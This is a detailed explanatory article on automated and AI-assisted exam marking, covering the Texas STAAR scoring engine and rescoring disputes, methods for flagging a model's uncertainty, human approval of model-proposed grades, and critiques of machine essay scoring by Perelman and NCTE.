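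While pupils are taking the tests, people start scoring a random sample of the new answers. A few days after testing ends, Cambium retrains the engine on part of that sample and rescores everything. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported the agency's assurance that the engine does not learn from one answer to the next and always defers to its original programming. The claim about original programming is hard to reconcile with the study, because the retrained version produced the engine's final scores.

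Software gives unusual answers one of nine condition codes. Six mean an automatic zero, with no human reading. They cover answers that are blank, consist of a refusal such as "I don't know", are mostly in Spanish, have too few words (eight or fewer for an essay), repeat the same text, or copy 80% of their text from the passage or the question. The other three send an answer to an expert scorer if it is full of words that were not in the engine's training data, has an odd score, or resembles answers to which people have given codes of their own. An odd score might be a high one for a very short essay, or one on which the engine's two models differ by more than a point.

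People score a random 10% of the answers that don't receive an automatic zero, as a check on the engine. Whether any of the others go to a person depends on the engine's confidence. To estimate that confidence, Cambium checks whether the engine's score matches the human score on each of a set of answers kept out of the training data. It then fits a statistical model that predicts a match from the pattern of the engine's outputs.

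Suppose the engine gives two essays a 4 for ideas. In the first essay, it assigns the 4 a probability of 0.80. In the second, it assigns 0.36 to a 4 and 0.34 to a 3, so its confidence in that score should be lower. Software turns the confidence values into percentiles, and answers below the tenth percentile go to a person. Because this threshold is relative, it picks out roughly the least certain tenth of the engine's scores, whether the engine would match people on 90% of those answers or on 30%.

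The people who mark these answers do not see the engine's score, and their score replaces it. Two people read each essay, and an expert settles the score for any trait on which they differ by more than one point. Short answers get one reading, except for a quarter that get a second, and an expert settles any difference between the two scores.

In spring 2024, people scored 28.2% of about 9.7 million answers, and the engine alone scored 71.8%.

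| Why a person scored the answer | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Condition code | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| All reasons | 27.8% | 29.2% |

The low-confidence share is well above 10% because the original engine and the retrained one each flagged their own least certain tenth.

### The 2024 results

Cambium took its limits on QWK and average scores from the ones ETS had used for the GRE. For short answers, it also required the engine's rate of exact agreement with the human score to be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. In the random sample, every question met the limits.

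| Answers | Exact agreement, two people | Exact agreement, engine and people | QWK, two people | QWK, engine and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, random sample | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Short answers, low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Essay ideas, random sample | – | 49–59% | – | 0.86–0.92 |
| Essay ideas, low confidence | – | 33–50% | – | 0.51–0.76 |
| Essay conventions, random sample | – | 54–61% | – | 0.81–0.88 |
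| Essay conventions, low confidence | – | 27–44% | – | 0.38–0.67 |

The short-answer figures are averages over 16 questions, and the essay figures are ranges over eight questions. The essay rows have no figures for two people because each essay's mark is already the sum of both readers' scores.

The comparison on short answers slightly favors the engine, because its scores are compared with human scores after experts have settled any differences, while the figure for two people compares their scores before that step. The essay results are weaker than they appear from the QWKs. On ideas, the engine and the human readers gave different totals to nearly half of the essays in the random sample, and the totals differed by two points or more, on a scale of 0 to 6, for between 7% and 13% of essays. None of the limits for essays tests exact agreement.

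The confidence estimate identifies answers on which the engine performs badly. In the low-confidence group, exact agreement between the engine and human scorers on short answers fell by about 15 points. But agreement between two people also fell, by about 6 points on short answers and 12 points on the individual readers' essay scores. Many of these answers are hard for anyone to score, so human marks on them are also less certain.

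The study gives no agreement figure for the answers that only the engine scored, but the random sample allows a rough estimate for the short ones. If about 18% of short answers are low-confidence and the engine matches people on 72.5% of those, it must match them on about 90% of the rest to reach 87.1% overall. At that rate, a person would have given a different score to about one in ten of the short answers that no person read. The same calculation gives about 86% agreement between two human readers for these answers, so a single human reading would not obviously have been better.

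The condition code for unfamiliar vocabulary was less useful than the one for odd scores. Experts gave a zero to at least 97% of the answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, so their review of about 65,000 answers mostly confirmed zeros. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these answers to experts. Of the sixth-grade essays flagged for odd scores, experts gave 48% no points for ideas and 14% a 5 or 6.

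The random sample leaves out essays that automatically received a zero, which made up about 10% of all essays (some 320,000) and nearly 16% of third-grade essays. The study has no human scores to test the rules on copying and length, which involve more judgement than giving a zero to a blank page.

### When the model is confident and wrong

In the check and averaging arrangements, a flag means that a person and a model have scored the same answer differently. A low-confidence flag in Texas is only a prediction that they would differ, based on the engine's outputs alone. Nobody has to read the answer before it is flagged, but this method cannot catch mistakes the engine makes with high confidence.

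If an essay deserved 8 out of 10 and the engine confidently gave it 4, the first reader under the check arrangement would probably give it about 8, and the gap would raise a flag. In Texas, the 4 would stand unless the essay fell in the random sample. People also mark many low-confidence answers that the engine has already scored correctly, as the 72.5% agreement on doubtful short answers shows.

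The random sample partly makes up for the missing human scores. If the engine starts scoring one question too low, daily comparisons with human scores should reveal it. The agency told the Austin Chronicle that it then pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores every affected answer. But a sample can only reveal patterns, so if the engine badly underrates one unconventional essay in a thousand, the question will still meet every limit in the study. Most of those pupils will keep the wrong mark unless somebody asks for a rescore.

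### Zero scores and rescoring requests

The first dispute was over the number of zero scores. The Dallas Express reported that 8 in 10 written responses in a high-school English exam got no points in the autumn of 2023. NBC DFW later reported that almost half of the pupils in Dallas had got zeros for their writing. The agency blamed a new rubric, under which an off-topic answer gets a zero however well written it is. It also pointed out that many of the pupils who took the 2023 exam were retaking it.

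The 2024 study gives the agency limited support. In all eight grades of the random sample, people gave zeros for ideas more often than the engine did. The gap was widest in fifth grade, where people gave a zero to 47% of essays and the engine to 38%. These figures come from the spring after the disputed exam and exclude the automatic zeros, so they don't rule out a fault in the first round.

Rescoring requests have caused a longer argument. A district can ask for a person to rescore a test, and it pays $50 if the score stays the same. KSAT reported 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. About 21% of the 2026 requests, more than 13,300, led to a higher score. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reported that rescoring raised the scores of 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted in 2025.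 In 2026, it raised 34% of more than 5,100.

These rates are less damning than they sound because rescoring can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, and districts choose the tests they expect to gain. In the 2024 study, a human score for ideas differed from the engine's on about 46% of essays, and was higher in about half of those cases. If people rescored random essays and kept only the increases, about 23% would gain on that trait alone. The statewide rates, 28% in the 2025 results available that July and 21% in 2026, are close to that figure.

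In a letter to one superintendent, the agency similarly attributed the changes to the variability of marking writing and said that districts had challenged human scores as well as the engine's. People had given 42% of the scores that rose in 2026, although they score only about a quarter of all answers. This makes it hard to blame the engine alone, but it does not show that people are less accurate, because they get the hardest answers and districts decide which tests to send back.

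The agency's other defence is weaker. It stresses that rescoring changed the scores of less than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on the reading tests. But nobody requested a rescore for most of the others, so the figure is little help in estimating how many of them have the wrong score.

Several districts sued in 2024, but in July 2025 Chief Justice Scott Brister rejected their claims about automated scoring. He wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which of them was right. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor on a committee that advises Texas on its tests, was a witness for the state and attributed the low scores to a real decline in achievement.

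The third-grade results from 2025 are much harder to explain as ordinary variation. Of roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent back, 85% gained points, and nearly 40% gained at least four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts sent back gained points. A year earlier, the engine and human scores for ideas had differed by two or more points on only 7% of third-grade essays. Even if the districts chose carefully which tests to send back, this looks like a fault in how people or the engine scored that year's essay.

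The Texas Education Agency does not appear to have published a study of its 2025 scoring. As of July 2026, its *Technical Digest* page listed scoring studies for 2023 and 2024 but none for 2025 or 2026. The public therefore cannot tell whether the agency adopted the changes it was considering in 2024, such as a larger random sample or a higher confidence threshold.

Some corrections in Texas had causes other than the engine's judgement, or causes that remain unclear. *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA* (CBS News) reports that the district's appeal led to better ratings for 44 schools, six of which rose by a letter grade. The state had rescored 4,300 tests by hand, and its education commissioner acknowledged errors in how it had processed some scores, according to CBS News. A separate correction affected 11 districts (Texas Public Radio, 2026). It involved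 very short typed answers, and the agency said the engine had scored none of them.

### A flag for marks near a boundary

The main change since 2024 is that an essay also goes to a person when the pupil is one point short of the next performance level. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, this rescoring is automatic from December 2025, ahead of a new state law that requires it from the 2027–28 school year.

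This flag is based on how much a small error would affect the pupil, not on how certain the engine is. It also catches many tests. Automatic rescoring affected 23% of grade 3–8 reading tests in the Northside district, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Northside then sent in 60 more tests for rescoring, and three reached a higher level.

The check can catch wrong fails but not wrong passes, because only pupils who narrowly miss the pass mark get another reading. That may be the right choice for a school test on which a wrong fail does more harm than a wrong pass, but it would be harder to defend for a medical licensing exam.

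Human readers may soon have less time to read essays. A new test replaces STAAR in 2027–28, and Region 4 ESC's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026) gives a deadline of two business days for the new test's results. The same slides mention automatic rescoring and an early writing test in April. The early test may leave time to read the essays before the deadline applies.

### How a language model can signal doubt

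The Texas confidence estimate depends on thousands of human-scored answers to the same question. A language model can score without them, so its operators have looked for signs of uncertainty in its output.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a confidence level, such as "low" or 85%, with each score. The model generates this level as text, so scores with a stated confidence of 85% won't necessarily match human scores 85% of the time. A model might also report 95% for nearly every answer, which would be useless for deciding which answers people should mark. An examining body has to compare the stated levels with human marks before it can choose a threshold.

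Another method is to have the model score the same answer several times, since its output varies a little from run to run. Dias, Breazeal and Rogers (2026), in *A Multimodal, Uncertainty-Aware, and Transparent AI Grading Tool for Scalable Automated Grading*, tested this on 95 university assignments in programming, written answers and recorded mock interviews. A small OpenAI model scored each question three times. Software then measured the spread of the scores by their entropy,

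$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

where *P(c)* is the share of the three runs that gave score *c*. If all three scores match, the entropy is 0. If two match, it is about 0.64, and if all three differ, it is about 1.10. The software converted this into a confidence level between 0 and 100%, accepted scores above 85% and required human review below 50%.

The method did not work. Entropy was not significantly higher on assignments where the model and the human average differed by at least ten percentage points. It correlated significantly with the size of the difference only in programming.

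A possible reason is that running the same model again is unlikely to reveal a bias that is present in every run. The model scored all 30 mock interviews lower than the human graders did, typically by about 15 percentage points. The test was small, though, and entropy could not vary much with only three runs and little randomness. The human graders agreed only moderately with each other, so some of the differences between their scores and the model's may come from their own marking.

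Operators can also compare several models, on the theory that different models are less likely to make the same mistake. The best-known figures for this method, 97.8% agreement with 61% of answers decided automatically, come from a study by Netresearch, a German software company. Its research team wrote up the study for ICALT, a conference on learning technologies, and summarises it in *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*, which also promotes the company's grading product.

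The study used 1,056 short answers to nine questions from an undergraduate course on Git, a tool for tracking changes to software. Each answer had a human label, and eight language models marked the answers under two versions of the instructions. When the team accepted only high-confidence decisions, marking under the strict version decided 80.0% of the answers automatically and matched the human label on 94.0% of those. When all eight models had to agree, the match with the human label rose to 97.8%, but the share of answers decided automatically fell to 61.0%.

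| Rule | Decided automatically | Of those, differ from the human label | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | about 845 | about 51 | about 211 |
| All eight models agree | about 644 | about 14 | about 412 |

These counts follow from the percentages. Requiring all eight models to agree adds about 201 human readings and prevents about 37 automatic decisions that differ from the human label, or between five and six extra readings for each decision prevented. That could be worthwhile in a licensing exam but not in a weekly quiz. In the 14 or so differing decisions that remain, either all eight models are wrong or the human label is.

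The rule leaves the harder answers to people, so the higher agreement of 97.8% applies only to the rest and does not mean that the models became better at marking. The answers were also short and about a technical subject. Eight models would rarely give the same total on an essay scale of 0 to 27, like the one Karjus and colleagues used, so an examining body would have to allow some difference between the totals or compare scores criterion by criterion.

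Netresearch also found that rewording the instructions shifted the balance between wrong passes and wrong fails, and it recommends a new audit after every such change. New questions are also a risk. In a separate competition on marking German science and technology answers, the team found that combining models helped on familiar types of question, but its largest single model did better on questions it had not seen. Texas usually releases its questions after using them, so each year's test needs new ones. An examining body in that position would need people to mark a fresh random sample at every session, even if its language model needed no training.

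## The model proposes a grade and a person approves it

In the approval arrangement, the model drafts a score and a reason for each criterion, and a person accepts, edits or rejects each draft before the candidate sees it. A person looks at every answer, unlike in Texas, where the engine alone scored most of them. But the reviewer sees the model's score before deciding on a final one, whereas the check and averaging arrangements need a human score given without seeing the model's.

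Schools and universities already mark a good deal of work this way. Agilix Labs, an American software company, reports in *BusyBee Reaches 3 Million K-12 Submissions* (2026) that its grading assistant has handled 3 million pieces of school work. Shakur, Kang and colleagues report in *OASIS* (2026) that UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas has used its own system since 2023 on more than 7,000 recorded and written performances.

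Supporters argue that the model can do the slow parts of marking while a person still makes every decision. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) interviewed five teaching assistants about how they marked economics essays and found that searching for the sentences relevant to each criterion took especially long. A model can find those sentences and draft a comment on them.

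Drafts from a model may also improve the comments students receive. Lu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. On the first assignment, half the students received comments that a teaching assistant had written alone, and half received comments written with the help of a model's drafts. The groups swapped for the second assignment. Students who received the model-assisted comments wrote revised essays that were about half a standard deviation better, but they did no better on a later test. The trial is good evidence about feedback, but it did not test whether having a person approve a model's grades makes them more accurate.

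### From rubric to released grade

One assignment in that course asked about policies such as a tax on farmers' water use. The example below uses two criteria from the assignment's rubric. The third criterion, the points and the essay are invented.

| Criterion (2 points each) | Proposed score | Assistant's action | Final mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond milk and oat milk are substitutes | 2 | Accepts | 2 |
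| Consumers and producers both bear the tax | 1 | Raises it; the last paragraph covers growers' losses | 2 |
| The policy has costs as well as benefits | 2 | Lowers it; the essay names no cost | 1 |
| Total | 5 | | 5 |

The instructor writes the rubric before marking begins. For the tax criterion, the model finds a passage about shoppers paying more, proposes 1 point and drafts a question about who else might bear the cost. The teaching assistant reads the essay, sees that the last paragraph mentions the growers, enters 2 points and deletes the question. The software stores both scores with the assistant's name and the time. After deciding the scores for all three criteria, the assistant releases the grade and comments to the student.

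The total is 5 before and after the review, although two of the three scores changed.

### Controls on the approval

The simplest control is to stop the software from releasing grades by itself. Steven Swanson, an engineering teacher, built a grading tool that could return a grade and comment before he had seen them. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (2026), he describes a student thanking him for an encouraging comment he had neither written nor read. The comment was accurate, but Swanson removed the feature in April 2026. He now reviews every draft on one screen.

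Software can also require an action on each criterion. In OASIS, the score for each criterion is provisional until a person accepts or overrides it. Lu and colleagues' tool leaves the score and feedback boxes empty, and filling them in takes the assistant more thought than pressing "accept". Other products make this step optional. *Pensieve Grader* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company that sells the product, explains that instructors can require manual confirmation or, for homework, rely on the model entirely. Changing one setting can therefore bring the approval arrangement closer to the exceptions arrangement.

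A record of changes helps to find recurring faults. OASIS stores the rubric, the instructions, the model's name and output, and the reviewer's actions. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, reviewers examined every question on which the human and model scores differed by at least half a mark. They logged 19 decisions on 8 of 20 papers. In eight cases they changed the human score to the model's, mostly because the model had given partial credit that they thought the student deserved. In seven they overrode the model, and five of those involved the same two questions, on which the model had matched keywords. An instructor with this log could fix the instructions for those two questions and recheck both on every paper.

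The record also needs a named marker, because a student who asks about a grade needs someone who can explain it. Swanson regrades contested work by hand. He has found that students challenge the model's scores more readily than his, which he considers an advantage of having a draft grade.

### GradeHITL: questions about the rubric

A reviewer has less to correct if the model interprets the rubric correctly. In *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2025) present GradeHITL, a system that generates questions about the rubric for an expert and uses the answers to improve the rubric. They argue that rubrics often contain specialist terms whose meaning a model cannot infer from marked examples alone.

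The model first scores answers that experts have already marked and writes out its reasoning for each. It then writes questions about the rubric and the examples. For the Estonian criterion on source texts, one question might be whether naming an author without quoting counts as attribution. Software ranks the questions by the model's uncertainty about the related scores and sends the top ones to the expert. It keeps a reply only if adding it to the instructions leads to correct scores on a set of test answers.

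Next, the model analyzes a batch of answers it scored wrongly and two of the stored questions and replies. It looks for what the errors have in common and adds rules to the rubric to prevent them, without changing the experts' original wording. The software repeats this several times and keeps the versions of the rubric that agree best with the experts. A separate program, trained by trial and error on other exam questions, chooses the two replies.

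Li and colleagues tested GradeHITL on 1,376 short answers to six questions about teaching mathematics. Two experts had marked each answer on a three-level scale, and a third had settled any disagreement. The system used 80% of the answers to improve the rubric and the other 20% to test it. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wherever it needed a language model. The figures below are averages over the six questions.

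| Method | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written instructions | 62.2% | 0.56 |
| GradeOpt, which revises the rubric without human replies | 79.5% | 0.74 |
| GradeHITL with replies chosen at random | 79.5% | 0.72 |
| GradeHITL with replies chosen by the trained program | 82.0% | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement came from revising the rubric automatically. The replies added 2.5 percentage points, or about 7 of the 275 test answers, and only when the trained program chose them. That gain may not be due to the expert, because one person answered only the top questions, a model answered the rest, and the experiment had no version in which a model answered them all. On the third question, GradeHITL had a lower QWK than GradeOpt (0.75 against 0.77), although Li and colleagues describe GradeHITL as consistently the best method.

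GradeHITL has no approval step, so the expert has no influence after the rubric is settled. An examining body could still use the method to prepare a rubric and then have people approve the scores. Participants in the British pilots described below also found that clear written criteria made the tools more accurate and consistent, according to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*.

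### A mathematics exam with flags for the instructor

In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) treat the model as decision support. It proposes scores and feedback, and the instructor remains responsible for the grade. With each score, the model must report the credit for each criterion, evidence from the answer, any missing or incorrect reasoning, a comment for the student and a confidence level from 0 to 100. It also flags answers that are ambiguous, have scores inconsistent with those of similar answers, or may have been affected by a file problem.

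A second pass then compares the scripts. Software sorts the answers to a question into small random groups, and a model looks for these problems within each group:

- a score that does not fit the rubric
- similar reasoning with different scores
- low confidence
- feedback that the student's answer does not support
- incomplete output

The software regroups the answers and repeats the comparison, then merges duplicate flags and ranks the cases by severity, effect on the score, and confidence. The instructor can approve, revise, or reject each score, using a checklist that includes whether the model's reason cites what the student wrote.

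Sapkota and Murshed tested only the proposed scores. They had six commercial model set-ups mark 28 scripts from an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions. Each set-up marked them under strict instructions, which required complete justification, and under lenient ones, which gave credit for valid ideas in imperfect form. The table gives the mean absolute error in points.

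| Model | Per question, strict | Per question, lenient | Exam total, strict | Exam total, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.46 | 8.16 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro Extended | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.70 | 11.79 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.39 | 13.75 |

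These errors are large. The paper's figures imply that the human totals spanned about 30 points, so even the best average error, 8 points, is more than a quarter of that range. The best set-ups matched only 22% of the human question scores exactly, so an instructor who agreed with the human markers would have to change about 153 of the 196 draft scores.

The lenient instructions reduced the error for every model, but they did not always improve the ranking of students. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation with human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. Sapkota and Murshed added the lenient version after early runs showed that the strict one was too harsh, so the improvement might be smaller on a new exam. Without a second set of human scores, they could not tell how much of the error came from the human marking.

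The results also suggest a weakness in the proposed flags. Under the strict instructions, ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking's errors on the seven questions add up to about 16 points per script, and its totals were also off by about 16 points. That can happen only if nearly all the errors on a script go in the same direction. If a model grades everyone equally harshly, its scores look consistent when software compares them with each other. The instructor would have to notice the harshness by reading the answers, including some unflagged ones.

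### The Jisc pilots and a Yorkshire school

Jisc, a non-profit organisation that supports British universities and colleges with technology, began a year-long pilot of AI marking in 2025. According to its *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*, 38 institutions took part. They tried three education products, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, and a second strand of the project covered general chatbots. Some institutions used the tools on current coursework and others on old scripts. Jisc let the institutions make most decisions but required a person to oversee any AI marking.

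That requirement proved harder to meet than Jisc had expected. *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (2026) reports a risk that teachers would follow the model's feedback instead of judging it critically, an example of anchoring. Some institutions also noticed that running the same work through a tool twice could give slightly different results, though Jisc points out in *Formative First* (2026) that teachers differ too.

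Jisc recommends dual marking, also called parallel marking. The teacher reads the work and makes notes before seeing the model's draft, then uses those notes to criticise the draft. The model writes a second draft from the teacher's comments. To save time, the teacher concentrates on the overall quality of the work and its most notable features, while the model goes through the criteria and writes detailed feedback.

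Wensleydale School in Yorkshire tried an AI system on mock exams with long written answers. EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, which relies on a BBC report, says that teachers' workload rose because they were still marking the papers alongside the system. This extra work comes from testing the system and might disappear later. The school also paid about 45p per long answer, many times what the model alone cost in the Estonian study (less than three cents per essay). At 45p per answer, marking ten long answers from each of 100 pupils would cost £450.

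### Evidence on time saved

Jisc's interim findings give no figures for hours saved. Its *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2025) mentions the effort staff put into setting up the tools and learning to use them. Tom Moule, who leads the work, said in Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) that more oversight reduces the time saved. Two months later, in *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), he suggested that the benefit may be richer and faster feedback for the same effort.

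The large percentages come from developers. Yang and colleagues claim that Pensieve cuts grading time by 65% on average, but they estimated this with a formula:

$$t_{\text{with}} = t_{\text{avg}}\,(IJ - c)$$

Here *t*<sub>avg</sub> is the usual time per answer, *I* is the number of students, *J* is the number of problems, and *c* is the number of answers that the model grades correctly with high confidence. The formula counts no time for those *c* answers.

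Suppose 200 students each answer five problems and each answer takes two minutes to grade, for a total of 2,000 minutes. A 65% saving means *c* is 650. Yang and colleagues report that high-confidence grades match the instructor's 95.4% of the time, so there would be about 681 high-confidence grades in all, including 31 that differ from the instructor's. The formula works only if the instructor knows which 31 to check. If the instructor also spends 30 seconds checking each of the 650 matching grades, the saving falls to about 49%.

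Queen Mary University of London's *Delivering rubric aligned real time feedback with EduMark AI* claims a 50–60% reduction in marking time for a tool developed there. But the university's *EduMark AI* page describes the pilot as "shadow marking", in which teachers and the model assessed the same work at the same time. That setup seems unlikely to measure how long a teacher would take to approve the model's drafts.

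Teachers give mixed accounts of whether AI saves them time. In The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, a teacher in Singapore said six rounds of feedback took three weeks with Markly, the Education Ministry's tool, instead of most of a term. He had left its grading feature off. In a YouGov survey of British teachers, reported in TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI*, 35% said they worked fewer hours because of AI and 55% said their hours were unchanged. Only 8% used AI for marking, so the survey is weak evidence about whether approving AI-proposed grades saves time.

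### When approval becomes a click

A reviewer under pressure can glance at the work and the draft and then click "next". Jisc at first blamed a lack of diligence but later saw that people adopt the tool to save time, which requires some trust in its output. A reviewer who checks everything thoroughly has little reason to use it.

A reviewer who approves grades carelessly could let serious errors through. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* describes a study of 50 bioscience essays in which ChatGPT and a human marker differed by as much as 40 marks out of 100. The model tended to raise the marks of weak essays and lower those of strong ones. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment* reports on a Cambridge project in which model and human marks fell in the same degree band only 35% to 63% of the time, depending on the university. If the human marks were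 right, a careful reviewer would have moved at least a third of the model's proposed grades to another band.

A high approval rate is therefore not reassuring on its own. Agilix Labs reports that teachers now approve 63% of BusyBee's proposed grades without edits, up from 48% a year earlier, and presents this as growing trust. The proposed grades may have improved, or teachers may be checking them less. The same doubt applies to model-drafted rubrics. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) describes a school pilot in which most of the teachers surveyed made minor changes to such rubrics and none made major ones.

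The designers reply that the software and the working routine can make people exercise judgement. Swanson says reviewers must check the work against the rubric, and Moule wants a clear division of labour that gives the person the more expert role. Dual marking applies this by having the teacher form a view first.

That is a reasonable answer for coursework feedback. It is less convincing for a high-stakes exam, because the criterion scores make up the mark, and under Jisc's division of labour the model scores the criteria. If the teacher scores every criterion before seeing the model's draft, the model becomes a second marker and mostly saves time on writing comments, which many exam candidates never receive. Moule himself considers AI "a long way off" from a role in assessments that count toward a qualification.

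An examining body that still wanted to use approval could test its reviewers, much as English examination boards monitor their examiners. It could mix in drafts with known errors and count how many each reviewer corrects. Unlike an approval rate, that count would distinguish a reviewer who agrees with good drafts from one who has stopped reading them.

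## The case for leaving the model's score out of the mark

In all four arrangements, the model's score can affect a candidate's mark, if only by determining who reads the answer again. Many American writing teachers oppose even that. Teaching and Learning in Higher Ed (2013) reported the launch of their petition in March 2013, and Sassi and Gere (2014) reprint the text in *Professionals Against Machine Scoring of Student Essays in High-Stakes Assessment*. The signatories want no computer scoring of essays in "any decision affecting a person's life or livelihood". They call it indefensible even where a person also scores the essay, so they reject the check arrangement too.

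A month later, the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), an American professional association, approved a similar statement, *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. Both documents make many complaints, but their principled case rests on three independent claims: a program does not read for meaning, students tailor their writing to whatever scores it, and marking is part of what teachers owe their students.

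### A program does not read for meaning

According to NCTE, computers cannot judge logic, clarity, quality of evidence or humour, so they measure cruder things instead. Some systems score vocabulary by how long and rare the words are, and the development of ideas by how many sentences a paragraph has and how long they are. Such counts can predict human marks because stronger writers tend to write more and use rarer words, but the program has not assessed the ideas even when its scores match those marks.

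Developers of the older engines conceded much of this. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, quotes a 2010 paper by senior staff at the testing companies ETS and Pearson in *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017). They accepted that automated systems were poor at assessing an argument's logic or whether its ideas were well founded. Elijah Mayfield, who founded an essay-scoring company, complained in EdSurge's *Breaking Down Myths Behind Automated Essay Graders* (2013) that anyone who describes machines as "reading" essays has already lost the argument.

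NCTE also suspects that programs' scores match people's partly because examining bodies train people to mark like programs, for example by telling them not to judge whether an essay's facts are right. An essay full of invented facts could then get a high mark from both. Removing the program would not fix that, because the human markers would still follow the same instructions.

### The 2012 comparison and Perelman's critique

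The best-known evidence for the older engines came from a competition the Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2012. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared engines from nine suppliers, using 22,029 answers to eight questions from school tests in six American states. The suppliers trained their engines on 60% of the answers, with the human scores attached, and Shermis and Hamner tested the engines on 4,343 of the rest.

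Shermis and Hamner concluded that, overall, the engines could produce scores similar to human ones. The university's press release went further and claimed "virtually identical levels of accuracy".

Perelman disputed this in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2013, reprinted 2024). In five of the eight sets, answers averaged 99 to 173 words, which is a paragraph rather than an essay. Four of those five sets tested whether pupils had understood a text, and their rubrics gave no credit for the quality of the writing.

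His main objection was that the study judged people and engines by different standards. It measured people by how well two readers agreed with each other, but engines against a "resolved" score derived from the readers' scores. In four sets, the resolved score was the higher of the two readers' scores.

Suppose an answer falls exactly between a 3 and a 4, so each of two readers is equally likely to give either score. The readers will agree half the time. The resolved score, which is the higher of the two, will be a 4 three-quarters of the time. An engine that simply rounds all such answers up to a 4 will therefore match the resolved score 75% of the time and look much more reliable than the readers.

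The table shows how well two readers agreed and how well the median engine matched the resolved score. Set 2 appears twice because readers gave one score for content and style and another for grammar and spelling.

| Set | Resolved score | Exact agreement, two people | Exact agreement, median engine | QWK, two people | QWK, median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum of two readers | 64% | 44% | 0.73 | 0.78 |
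| 2, content and style | First reader only | 76% | 68% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2, grammar and spelling | First reader only | 73% | 66% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Higher of two | 72% | 69% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Higher of two | 76% | 65% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Higher of two | 59% | 68% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Higher of two | 63% | 64% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 7 | Sum of two readers | 28% | 12% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 8 | Sum, with a third reader for some | 29% | 16% | 0.61 | 0.68 |

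Set 2 is the only set in which people and engines were judged by the same standard, their agreement with the first reader. The second reader beat all nine engines on exact agreement and QWK in that set. The median engine's QWK was 0.10 lower than the second reader's on both scores, the largest shortfall ETS allowed on the GRE.

On the sets that used a sum, the engines did better than people on QWK and worse on exact agreement. The use of a sum partly explains both results. A sum, like an average, has proportionately less random error than one reader's score, so it is easier to track closely. But it also has more possible values, so it is harder to match exactly. In set 1, each reader chose from six scores, while an engine had to match a total between 2 and 12. Perelman counts the readers' higher exact agreement in that set as a win for people, although the comparison was unfair to the engines.

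Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that most of the criticisms did not make sense, and he accused Perelman of sniping from the sidelines. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, which he had agreed not to do as a condition of testing the companies' software. He also said that some of the data were already public. According to Perelman, Shermis's team later released the scores of seven of the nine engines, and Shermis disputed the importance of the higher-score rule in a 2014 article.

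The claim of virtually identical accuracy was too strong. Perelman cites a later analysis by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang, both of ETS, which had its own engine in the competition. They also found the human readers more reliable. Still, the one fair comparison covers a single question, which is too little to show how much less reliable than people the engines were in general.

A better result for the engines would not have answered NCTE's objection, because agreement with human scores is not enough to justify using a program in a test. Shermis himself accepted this in 2014.

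### Students write for whatever scores them

Machine scoring can do harm even if the machine makes no mistakes. If a program rewards long essays and rare words, teachers whose schools depend on the results have a reason to teach students to use both. Perelman argues that adding a human marker does not remove the problem. When half the score comes from a program, students must write in a way that earns marks from both the program and the human.

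There is some evidence that students tailor their writing to an automated scorer. NCTE's bibliography describes a 2008 study of 25 trainee English teachers who used one while drafting their work. Asked how they had used it, they most often said, in 16 responses, that they had tried to "please and then beat the scorer". The group was small, and the program was giving feedback on drafts. Students would have a stronger incentive to do this if it were marking their exams.

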